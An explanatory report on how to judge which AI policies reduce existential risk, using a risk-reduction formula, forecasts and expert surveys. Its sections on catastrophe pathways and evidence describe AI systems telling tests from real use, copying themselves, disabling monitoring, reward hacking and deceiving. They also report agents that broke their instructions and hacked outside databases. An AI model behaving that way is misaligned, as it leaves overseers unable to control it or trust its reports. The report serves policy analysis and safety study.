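# Which AI policies reduce existential risk from advanced AI, and how to tell

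## What separates existential-risk policy from general AI governance

AI governance consists of the laws, standards, institutions and company practices that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. Most of it deals with harms that already occur, such as a hiring tool that screens out qualified women, a faked nude photograph, or a chatbot that leaks medical records. A smaller branch addresses the risk that more capable systems cause a catastrophe or human extinction. *Advanced AI Governance*, a review of research in that branch, lists proposals that include temporary and permanent pauses on development, licensing, safety practices inside companies, controls on the inputs to AI, and new national and international institutions. A policy can be worthwhile without reducing the risk of extinction, so its effect on that risk needs to be assessed separately.

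### Existential and catastrophic risk

The usual definition of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who sorted dangers in *Existential Risks* by how many people they threaten and how badly. A stolen car is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal for its victims, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable. An existential risk is both global and terminal. His definition, as quoted in Torres's *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* (2015), covers outcomes that would either annihilate intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". People could therefore live through an existential catastrophe, for example under a tyranny that never ends. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, finds the notion still not completely clear. One open question is whether an event counts only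 if humanity never recovers, or as soon as it sharply lowers humanity's prospects.

A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large-scale harm, such as a million deaths, from which humanity could recover. Legislators sometimes use a much lower threshold. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), better known as SB 53, defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. According to a California State Assembly analysis of the bill, that harm must arise from a single incident.

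The difference matters for liability, which does much of its good by making a second accident less likely after the first. Suppose an AI-driven cyberattack kills 60 hospital patients and costs $2 billion. That is well over California's threshold, yet the families can sue, the developer pays and changes its product, and legislators close whatever gap the case exposed. After extinction, nobody is left to sue and there is no later accident to prevent. The prospect of damages may still make a company careful beforehand, but damages beyond what it could ever pay give it no further reason for care, because it loses no more by killing everyone than by killing enough people to bankrupt it.

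### How AI could cause a catastrophe

Loss of control would begin in training. Developers reward a system for good results, but they can't reliably tell from its inner workings what goals it has learned. Tests before release should reveal whether it has learned the wrong ones. But the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment with advisers from more than 30 countries, found that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed. The developer would then deploy the system, and people would give it accounts, code and money to manage. It would take steps that nobody wanted, such as copying itself elsewhere or disabling the software that monitors it. If it were capable enough, the people who noticed could no longer stop it. Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the capabilities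 to cause such a loss of control. But their evidence predates December 2025, so it doesn't cover the July 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents broke their instructions and hacked outside databases.

Misuse can cause a catastrophe even when an AI system obeys its user. Someone with little training who wants to kill people could get expert-level laboratory help from a model, obtain the materials, and release a pathogen that spreads before health authorities recognise it. Bengio and colleagues report that it is hard to assess how far the need for materials still prevents this. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices. A model could also find software flaws across power grids and hospitals and write code to exploit them faster than defenders can repair them. In one competition,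 an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Defenders have the same tools, and nobody yet knows whether attackers or defenders gain more. A cyberattack alone could be catastrophic, but it would probably have to set off something worse, such as a war, to be existential.

The third pathway is an extreme concentration of power. Rulers have so far needed other people, such as soldiers, officials and taxpayers, who can refuse to cooperate. A government or company with sole control of AI that does their work would need far fewer of them. It could ignore courts and elections, watch anyone who might organise against it, and keep power indefinitely. If it did keep power indefinitely, the second half of Bostrom's definition would apply, but whether its control would be permanent is contested. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by computer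 scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, counts concentration of power among the serious systemic effects of AI but argues that such effects are unlikely to be existential.

Competition between developers makes all of these risks more likely. A company that spends three extra months on testing may lose customers, investors and staff to one that doesn't, so each has a reason to cut testing short even if all of them would prefer a slower race. Bengio and colleagues describe the same pressure to put speed ahead of risk management, and an incentive to keep important information secret. Less testing raises the chance of losing control, hurried safeguards are easier for attackers to get past, and governments that believe the winner takes everything are tempted to back a national champion. But competition between several rivals of similar strength also makes it harder for a single dominant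 power to emerge. A policy that ends the race by leaving only one developer would therefore reduce the pressure to rush but increase the risk of concentrated power.

### Frontier developers and their rules

These chains start with a few companies, the frontier developers, which train models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Lawmakers usually identify them by training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, because a regulator can count it before anyone knows what the model can do. California's SB 53 applies above 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that the law covers about five to eight companies. Compute is an imperfect measure of capability because better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with less of it.

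A capability threshold is based directly on dangerous abilities. It sets a level of ability, such as giving a novice real help towards a biological weapon, at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. Developers set these thresholds in safety frameworks, which are their published rules for what they test and how they respond when a model reaches a threshold. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. Publication was mostly voluntary, but SB 53 requires large developers to publish theirs.

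All such rules assume that the developer keeps control of the model. The developer of an open-weight model gives up that control by publishing the trained parameters. Anyone with the hardware can then run and alter the model, including by removing its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it.

### Three tests for a policy

The pathways suggest three questions to ask about a proposed rule: whether it applies to the actors who could cause the catastrophe, whether it changes a decision before the harm is irreversible, and whether those actors will still follow it when doing so would set them back in the race. The third question matters because a rule that companies follow only when they lose little by it will fail when a dangerous model is also the most valuable one.

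| Policy | Reaches the relevant actors? | Changes a decision in time? | Holds when costly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on discriminatory hiring software | Hardly: it binds employers and their suppliers | No: it governs who gets a job | Depends on enforcement and politics |
| Ban on sexual deepfakes | Hardly: it binds people who make or share images | No: it governs images, not what developers build | Weakly, against anonymous users |
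| Duty to report incidents | Yes, if it covers frontier developers | Only if someone acts on the report | Doubtful, if the developer judges what counts |
| Limit on training above a set level | Yes, within the jurisdiction | Yes, before the model exists | Only with verification |

The hiring and deepfake rules fail on the first two questions because they were written for other purposes. Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which dealt with discrimination in decisions such as hiring, also shows how a rule's cost can lead lawmakers to weaken it. xAI and the US Justice Department sued over the act, and the state replaced it with a lighter law based on notices before any court had ruled (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

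Incident reporting is the intermediate case. A report helps prevent a disaster only if a near miss comes first and the official who reads about it can order a change. A training limit has the best timing, but for the same reason it costs companies the most and gives them the strongest motive to evade it or move abroad.

These questions suit rules on developers. A vaccine stockpile fails the first question but could still interrupt the biological pathway at a later step. Passing all three also doesn't show how much a policy lowers the risk.

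### Whether the two agendas compete

Much of ordinary AI regulation would also help against extreme risk. A regulator that hires engineers to examine lending software can also have them examine frontier models. Court rulings on who is liable for a chatbot's bad advice create precedents for larger harms. Narayanan and Kapoor, who doubt the extreme scenarios, include transparency duties, adverse-event reporting and whistleblower protection among the measures that help whichever view of AI proves right. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political harms of present systems can magnify other existential risks. It describes how this could happen but leaves the question of how likely it is to later work. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) rejects any sharp disciplinary boundary between catastrophic and other harms.

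The opposite complaint is that talk of extinction crowds out everything else. A 2023 *Nature* editorial urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today"; *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) quotes it and asks why anyone should have to choose. Ethan Mollick of the Wharton business school was still making the complaint in November 2026, when he said doomsday hype was "stealing all the attention" (Mills, *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*, 2026). Ball argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the AI industry itself imposed the extinction story.

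Experiments have found little evidence that talk of existential risk distracts the public from AI's immediate harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read none. In the first experiment, the existential headlines raised people's rating of AI's capacity to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, and their rating for immediate harms also rose, by 0.18. In the second, people who read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this fell just short of significance after correction for multiple tests, and the third and largest experiment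 did not reproduce it. In every group, people thought the immediate harms were more likely than the existential ones.

An online survey using five headlines is weak evidence of how legislatures spend their time or foundations spend their money. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) looked more widely and found the claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms largely unsupported, because attention to those harms had held steady or grown alongside such talk. But attention to both could grow while one still took a larger share at the other's expense, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the effect on institutions, funding and regulators as an open question.

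Existential-risk policy and general AI governance seem most likely to compete for political capital. In September 2026 Senate negotiators had a draft that would let Washington block unsafe models and would also override state AI laws, as Stan reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Depending on the drafting, such a bargain could give up state protections against ordinary harm in exchange for protection against extreme risk. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill that covers only developers above 10^26 operations, would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). It would not affect generally applicable law or rules for AI's users. States would therefore lose most of their power over frontier safety but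 largely keep their hiring rules. One of the bill's sponsors has since proposed that stronger state laws survive.

Federal and state governments can also split the two agendas between them. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, would leave deepfakes, fraud and children's safety to the states and give catastrophic risks to the federal government, as Keith reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). But frontier safety still competes for scarce committee time. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects it to share the agenda with data centers, cybersecurity, jobs and civil rights.

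### The view that extreme risk is too speculative

Some critics hold that the risk of extinction should not shape AI policy at all. Narayanan and Kapoor make the fullest case. They call a risk speculative when nobody knows whether its true probability is zero and further research could settle the question. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. It was already either going to hit or going to miss, and more observations settled which. Nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because no measurement made today will reveal whether one happens. Narayanan and Kapoor class catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend, as speculative. They also expect a system that misreads its instructions to fail in minor jobs long before anyone trusts it with major ones.

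Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that the published probabilities rest on personal judgment. Insurers can estimate risk from past accidents and astronomers can calculate it from physics, but human extinction by AI has no comparable past cases, and there is no such theory of technological progress and its control. The judgments also differ widely. In a forecasting tournament held in late 2022, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median specialist forecaster put it at 0.38%.

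A good track record cannot settle who is right when one person puts a risk at one in a hundred and another puts it at one in a million. Suppose one forecaster reports every true probability and another does the same but never goes below 1%. On a standard scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show with 95% confidence that the first is better.

Narayanan and Kapoor base their conclusion on legitimacy as much as on statistics. They argue that a democratic state should not limit people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so anyone who wants to restrict AI development must justify the risk estimate behind the restriction. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) observed that on many theories of value, even a small reduction in existential risk has enormous expected value. Narayanan and Kapoor compare such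 reasoning to Pascal's wager. They want governments to adopt policies that do good even if the risk is negligible.

The argument that nobody can estimate the risk is strong against any particular percentage but weaker as a guide to action. A reader's comment beneath the essay replies that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it, as the essay also claims, and that a sound policy should also do good if the risk is high. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus, adds that explicit probabilities at least let others check who has been right about AI progress. Bengio and colleagues call the underlying difficulty an evidence dilemma, since early action may entrench useless rules and waiting for proof may leave society exposed. Policymakers can proceed without a number by examining the pathways to catastrophe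 and the assumptions behind them, as Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* recommends from a sceptical position.

Sceptics of existential risk and people who worry about it can agree on reporting duties and whistleblower protection, but they disagree about who should have powerful AI. Narayanan and Kapoor favour open releases, more competition and several regulators, so that no single failure is decisive. They concede that this might make a superintelligent system harder to control, and they advise governments to pursue such measures cautiously and stay ready to change course. Governments can do that with competition rules, but they can reverse a policy on open weights only for future releases, because they cannot retrieve a model that people have already downloaded.

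## How to estimate how much a policy reduces the risk

Most serious proposals only partly pass the tests of reach, timing and cost. An audit law might cover nearly every frontier developer but change little about what they do. A treaty to halt training would change a great deal but will probably never come into force. To choose between them, a funder or legislator needs to estimate how much each would lower the probability of catastrophe.

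### Building the formula

The estimate multiplies a few quantities for each pathway from AI to catastrophe, adds up the pathways, and subtracts any risk that the policy creates:

Risk reduction = Δp × Σ(h × c × k × e) − s

Inside the brackets, h is the probability that a pathway ends in catastrophe if nobody adopts the policy. The share of that danger that comes from people and companies the policy covers is c. A national law has a c below 1 if a foreign developer could cause the same disaster. Some covered actors will evade the policy, so k is the rate of compliance. The fraction of the hazard from compliant actors that the policy removes is e, which is below 1 because even an honest auditor can miss a flaw. Multiplying the four gives the fall in risk on one pathway once the policy is in force, and Σ means adding the results for all pathways.

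Δp is how much an effort to get the policy adopted raises the chance that it is in force. Including Δp makes the estimate a counterfactual contribution, meaning the difference the effort makes compared with what would have happened without it. If a bill is certain to pass, Δp is zero for its next supporter, however good the bill is. A parliament that can adopt a policy directly may set Δp at 100%. The last term, s, is the expected risk that the policy adds.

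The following example uses invented numbers to show the method. It compares a campaign for an audit law with an equally expensive campaign for a pause treaty, and includes only risk from the loss-of-control pathway.

| | Audit law | Pause treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Δp, added chance that it is in force | 10% | 1% |
| h, baseline risk from loss of control | 6% | 6% |
| c, share of the hazard within reach | 0.9 | 0.95 |
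| k, compliance | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| e, fraction of remaining hazard removed | 10% | 50% |
| Risk reduction once in force | 0.43 percentage points | 2.28 percentage points |
| Risk reduction from the campaign, before s | 0.043 percentage points | 0.023 percentage points |

Once in force, the treaty would reduce the risk about five times as much as the audit law. But a campaign for the treaty would raise its chance of adoption only a tenth as much as a campaign for the law would, so campaigning for the law reduces the risk more. That reduction, 0.043 percentage points, is roughly a one in 2,300 chance that the campaign averts a catastrophe.

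That ranking is fragile. The treaty ranks higher if e for audits is below about 5.3%. For example, if audits remove 5% of the hazard instead of 10%, the audit law's figure drops to 0.022. Even at 10%, the treaty ranks higher if its campaign adds more than about 1.9 percentage points to the chance of a treaty. Better estimates of how often audits change what developers do and how likely a treaty is would help settle the choice. Refining the 6% would not, because it multiplies both figures, so the order would be the same at 0.6% or 60%.

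The baseline matters again when the policies act on different pathways. An audit might also catch a model that would help someone build a biological weapon. With an invented h of 2% for that pathway, a c of 0.6 because the law doesn't reach many open-weight models, a k of 0.8 and an e of 5%, the audit law reduces the risk by another 0.005 points. Adding up pathways also requires care not to count one disaster twice, such as a system that escapes control and then releases a pathogen.

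### How a policy can add risk

The example so far has set s at zero, which overstates the benefit of both policies. Developers and officials might trust a model because it passed an audit, and so deploy it earlier or monitor it less. If this false confidence added 0.2 points of risk whenever the law was in force, the campaign's expected share would be a tenth of that, or 0.02 points. The audit law would then be worth 0.023 points, the same as the treaty. A treaty could also add risk, for example by driving training into secret military programmes, but it would have to add almost 2.3 points to cancel its benefit, compared with 0.43 for the audit law.

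Some side effects occur even if the policy never comes into force. Suppose the treaty campaign alienates moderate legislators and lowers the audit law's chances by five percentage points. The law would reduce the risk by 0.43 points if it were in force, so the expected loss is about 0.022 points, which nearly cancels the treaty campaign's expected benefit. Campaigners may hope that demanding a treaty instead makes an audit law look moderate. If it does, s is negative and the treaty campaign reduces the risk by more than the table shows.

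### What the formula leaves out

Estimating policies separately understates their effect when they depend on each other. Suppose that audits on their own remove 2% of the hazard, because no official can act on the findings, and that a legal power to halt models on its own also removes 2%, because no audit shows when to use it. Together they remove 20%. Someone who estimates them separately gets a total of 4% and may drop both. It is better to treat the pair as a single policy, with its own Δp for the chance that both are in force. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes a similar dependence in emergencies, when one organisation's response may be necessary for another's to work. It proposes a registry in which developers, cloud companies and government agencies file their plans for given scenarios, so that a public authority can find the gaps before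 a crisis.

Policies that buy time are also hard to fit into an estimate, because a delay removes no hazard by itself and its value depends on what people do with the extra months. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives some idea of how much slower progress might help. In May and June 2026 the institute asked a panel of experts how likely AI was to cause, by 2100, a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the chance at 2% if progress to 2030 is slow and AI remains a capable assistant, and at 10% if progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

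The eight-point gap doesn't measure how much a law that slows AI down would reduce the risk. Progress might be slow because the technology is harder than expected, which no law could reproduce. But deliberate slowing could still help, because forecasters on both sides said that faster progress leaves policy and society less time to adapt.

Delay also keeps options open. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Charles Jones, 2025) cites Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, who showed that it can be best to adopt a transformative technology late if its harm is irreversible. It also cites Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell, who suggest nearly the opposite. In their view, a society can be advanced enough to face high risk but not yet rich enough to spend sufficiently on safety, so faster growth may get it through the dangerous period sooner. Which view fits AI depends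 on whether safety improves mainly with wealth or with time to study the systems.

A single expected value can also hide doubt about whether a policy helps at all. A policy with a 55% chance of cutting the risk by one point and a 45% chance of raising it by one point has an expected benefit of 0.1 points, the same as a policy that is certain to cut the risk by 0.1 points. But if a government could first find out whether the uncertain policy helps, and adopt it only if it does, the expected benefit would be 0.55 points. That is a reason to try the uncertain policy on a small scale, or to pass it as a law that expires unless legislators renew it.

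The last omission is the date the policy takes effect. A policy can't prevent a catastrophe that happens before then, so h should exclude that earlier risk. Assuming rapid progress, the institute's median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. On those figures, a treaty that took effect in 2030 could address about nine tenths of the risk through 2100, and one that took effect in 2050 could address half. Someone who expects dangerous AI within three years should heavily discount a treaty that takes eight years to negotiate, and may do better with a modest rule that an agency can adopt this year.

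### Estimates of the baseline risk

The best-known source for h is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, which produced the extinction estimates of 3% and 0.38%. It brought together superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-term predictions, and domain experts, including the AI experts who gave the 3% estimate. The organisers paid participants for persuading others, yet few changed their minds, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, think participants may have looked mainly for evidence that confirmed their existing beliefs, because nobody would check forecasts about 2100 any time soon.

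The experts were not a random sample of their fields. According to readers' comments under the announcement, 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Concern about existential risk is common in that movement. About half the experts also dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The 3% figure is therefore a poor measure of what AI experts in general believe, though these facts don't show that it is too high.

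Other estimates cover different outcomes and time spans. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) stresses that a probability of avoiding extinction means little without its time span and assumptions, and that a catastrophe could kill billions without causing extinction. Many published figures lack a time span. For example, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports the answers of 1,321 AI researchers who were asked, with no end date, how likely AI is to cause extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment. The median answer was 5%, the mean was 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0 to 70%.

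Kauk put the same question to 241 language models. Their answers had a median of 10% and varied much less than the human estimates, but they don't independently confirm those estimates. 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the answers probably echo training data that includes the published polls. Averaging them with the human estimates would count some of the same guesses twice.

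| Who answered | Outcome | Period | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Extinction from AI | By 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | Extinction from AI | By 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from AI | None given | 5% |
| Expert panel 2026, slow progress | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people | By 2100 | 2% |
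| Expert panel 2026, rapid progress | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people | By 2100 | 10% |

These figures need two adjustments before they go into the formula. They cover all AI pathways together, so an analyst must divide them between loss of control, misuse and the rest. They also account for policies that the respondents expect governments to adopt. The median expert on the 2026 panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, and some panellists expected early accidents to lead to protective rules before a catastrophe could grow so large. Without new policy, the risk must therefore be higher than the forecast, and using the forecast as h will undervalue the policies that forecasters expected.

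### How good the evidence on loss of control is

For loss of control, researchers can draw on experiments as well as opinions. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviews 19 studies of eight properties that could make an AI system hard to control, including strategic deception, self-preservation and reward hacking (gaming the measure developers use to reward the system). Three of the paper's authors independently rated each study on whether it measured the property it was meant to measure, how much of that property it covered, and whether the result would hold in real use.

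Six of the eight properties were rated "weakly plausible". Autonomous replication was rated "speculative" because the only two studies gave conflicting evidence. Situational awareness, which includes a system's knowledge of itself, was rated "weakly implausible". This last rating is the least certain, because stricter scoring makes it "highly implausible" and more generous scoring could make it "weakly plausible". It also fits poorly with the *International AI Safety Report*'s finding that models now more often distinguish tests from real use.

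These are grades for evidence, and nobody can convert them into a value of h. Uuk and colleagues warn that "weakly plausible" does not mean that the risk is unlikely. Seven assessments concerned deception, more than any other property, but often in artificial settings. No study scored high on whether its results carry over to real use. Researchers may never get results that do for the most dangerous abilities, because a responsible researcher can't let a model spread across the internet to find out whether it can. The systems in the studies date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the review leaves out the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. The review doesn't support a confident estimate in either direction.

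The review is more useful for estimating e. Tests of how a model behaves when it has a reason to deceive produced more reliable evidence than tests of its answers to questions about itself, which it may have memorised. An audit law that required the behavioural tests should therefore remove more of the hazard than one that relied on those answers.

### Simulating what a policy would do

The effect of a policy is harder to estimate than the baseline because few people have been asked about it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offers a crude indication. It surveyed 272 experts on the chance of outcomes such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses by 2030. They put that chance above 10% for 18 of 24 AI risks under business as usual, but for only five with pragmatic mitigations. They evidently expect mitigation to help a good deal, but the number of risks above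 10% can't be used to calculate e for any single policy.

*Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) uses language models instead. It starts with short stories about a harm from AI about five years in the future. A language model rewrites each story as if a chosen set of policies were in force. A second model, aligned with ratings by members of the public, scores how much less severe and widespread the harm has become. The researchers then weigh this improvement alongside the policies' cost and popularity. A search program tries many combinations of policies and keeps improving on the best. The 31 measures against political manipulation alone allow more than two billion combinations.

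This method directly tries to deal with policies that work only together. But it measures how much people think the harm in a story has been reduced, as Barnett and colleagues themselves stress. They applied it to political manipulation, unemployment and media sensationalism, which the public has some experience of. Nobody can draw on experience to judge whether a policy has reduced the danger in a story about a superintelligent system, and a language model could easily write a convincing story in which a useless audit works.

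A simulation is more useful if someone can check it against what happened. *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 35 studies that simulated people with language models, which found that 15 had tested their results only for plausibility. The paper introduces a benchmark built from 1,233 laws and other policy documents. A model must predict whether a measure passes, which of 34 kinds of actor it affects, and whether each gains or loses. The researchers score it on measures from 2024 onwards. Further training on the historical record gave the best predictions of who gains and who loses, and letting simulated actors reason separately did not improve on them.

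Such tests could improve estimates of two inputs to the formula. Better predictions of which bills pass would help estimate Δp, although a campaigner also needs to know how much the campaign changes the odds. Better predictions of who is affected would help estimate c. The tests can't be used to estimate e for extinction, because no policy is known to have prevented it.

### How much the reduction is worth

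To set a budget, a government also has to put a price on the reduction. Jones starts from the value of about $10 million that American agencies place on a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual GDP per person. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

Jones then considers how effective the spending would be. His baseline case has a one-time 1% risk of extinction in ten years' time. He assumes that half of that risk would remain however much was spent, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the rest. The best policy in this case is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. This counts only people alive today. If the danger is 20 years away, the best share falls to 10.2% a year, because there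 are more years in which to spend.

The best amount to spend depends heavily on assumptions about how much spending reduces the risk. Jones ran 10 million simulations with different values, including extinction risks from zero to 2%. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP but was zero in a third of the simulations. It is also zero if the risk is 0.1% and everything else stays at the baseline.

Growiec and Prettner reach a stronger result in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). They find that even on the AI researcher Yann LeCun's very low risk estimates, a planner acting for society would pay at least 10% of consumption each year to avoid the risk. That figure assumes the payment would guarantee a good outcome, which no policy on offer does. Both calculations make a strong case for funding research into what works, but they don't show which policy a government should adopt.

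### Whether the probabilities are too soft to use

Critics object that such probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy, and the tournament gives them good evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* examined the 38 questions with known answers. Participants who forecast more accurately over the short run did not tend towards higher or lower estimates of existential risk. Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. The experts were less wrong about AI, but this is not a clear reason to trust them more, because the two groups were about equally accurate across all the questions.

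The wording of a question can affect an estimate more than the respondent's knowledge does. When the tournament's organisers surveyed the public, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by a factor of about a million, as a reader pointed out in a comment on the announcement. A member of the institute's staff replied that the size of the effect had surprised the organisers. He expected a smaller effect among experts, who had usually thought about the subject before, and among superforecasters, who are used to probabilities, but nobody had tested this.

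The usual reply is that people who choose without probabilities make the same guesses without stating them. A foundation that accepts the other inputs in the worked example and funds the audit campaign is in effect betting that audits remove more than 5.3% of the hazard, even if nobody there has thought about the number. If the foundation writes the number down, a former auditor can object that it is far too high. A government that adopts neither policy is also guessing, because it is treating the benefit as smaller than the cost.

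This reply shows that guesses are unavoidable, but it doesn't make them any better. Numbers can also mislead. A minister who hears that a law cuts extinction risk by 0.043 percentage points may take this for a measurement, and an advocate can adjust five inputs until the favoured policy wins. Mengesha instead recommends robust decision making, in which analysts test each policy across hundreds of plausible futures and look for the conditions under which it fails. Policymakers then don't have to agree on one forecast, though they still need to agree on guesses about which futures are plausible and how a policy would work in each.

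The formula can serve the same purpose if its users enter ranges and look for where the decision changes. Comparing two policies on the same pathway doesn't require agreement on the baseline risk, which makes the objection much weaker. The objection still applies when a policy has side effects of a fixed size. Suppose the audit campaign adds 0.01 percentage points of risk as a side effect, and all AI extinction risk comes from loss of control. If the baseline is the tournament experts' 3%, the campaign lowers the risk by about 0.012 points overall, but if it is the superforecasters' 0.38%, the campaign raises the risk by 0.007 points.

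## What expert surveys say about which measures work

The hardest quantity to estimate is how much of a hazard a policy removes. One way to estimate it is to ask experts, and at least five studies since 2022 have done something like this. Their respondents strongly favour audits, risk assessments and incident reports. But most respondents said only whether they liked a measure, which is much easier than estimating how much it would help.

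### Catastrophe with and without mitigation

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which appeared in June 2026, is the newest of the five studies. It used a Delphi process, in which the 272 experts answered anonymously, read each other's scores and reasons, and could then revise their answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. Each expert needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions. Experts rated only the risks on which they claimed expertise, so between 34 and 163 people rated each of the 24 risks.

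For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by September 2030. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The scale also covered harms that are hard to count, such as a global collapse of democracy. The researchers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion but raised it after a pilot because some of the risks already cost more than that every year.

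A catastrophe on this scale can fall far short of an existential one. AI-assisted fraud that cost $150 billion would qualify even if nobody died. This is one reason the experts' percentages are so much higher than those from earlier forecasting tournaments, whose participants put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%. The researchers point out that a catastrophe in those tournaments could mean 800 million deaths.

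The experts gave one set of answers for business as usual, in which nobody adds new measures against AI risks, and another for "pragmatic mitigations". Five of the risks bear most directly on the pathways to existential catastrophe:

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
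| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

These results can't rank individual policies, because the researchers didn't specify the mitigations. They told the experts only to assume that organisations and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" against AI risks. They kept the description short because a specific budget, such as a share of GDP, might have anchored people on a number whose practical meaning was unclear even to experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges that different experts may therefore have imagined different packages. One might have pictured compulsory audits and another better cybersecurity. The researchers also didn't ask which mitigations would work or how easy each risk would be to reduce.

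The main result, a fall from 18 to five in the number of risks above 10%, also depends heavily on the choice of threshold. Misalignment, the risk closest to loss of control, is not among the five because the experts put it at 9%. Environmental harm is included at 12%, an estimate from the smallest group of experts. The researchers treat 10% as a reference level and warn that small changes to the scale could move a risk across it.

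For the five risks in the table, experts estimated that mitigation would remove roughly 40% to 60% of the chance of catastrophe. If they are right, a single audit law would probably remove less, since it would be only one part of the mitigation package. A pause could achieve more than these figures suggest, because few experts would have counted a halt to frontier training as pragmatic and cost-effective. The figures also don't show how far the same measures would reduce the risk of extinction. Better fraud detection, for example, could prevent many $100 billion losses without making a superintelligent system any easier to control.

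The experts were clearer about who should act. For nearly every risk, they assigned high or primary responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They gave users and the public at most moderate responsibility. These ratings favour rules for developers over warnings to users, but they don't show which rules to choose.

### Which measures experts favour

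*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reports a survey in which 76 experts assessed 27 measures against four kinds of large-scale risk, which did not include loss of control. Incident reporting, third-party audits and risk assessment before release ranked highest. More than 60% of the experts agreed with each of them in all four risk areas.

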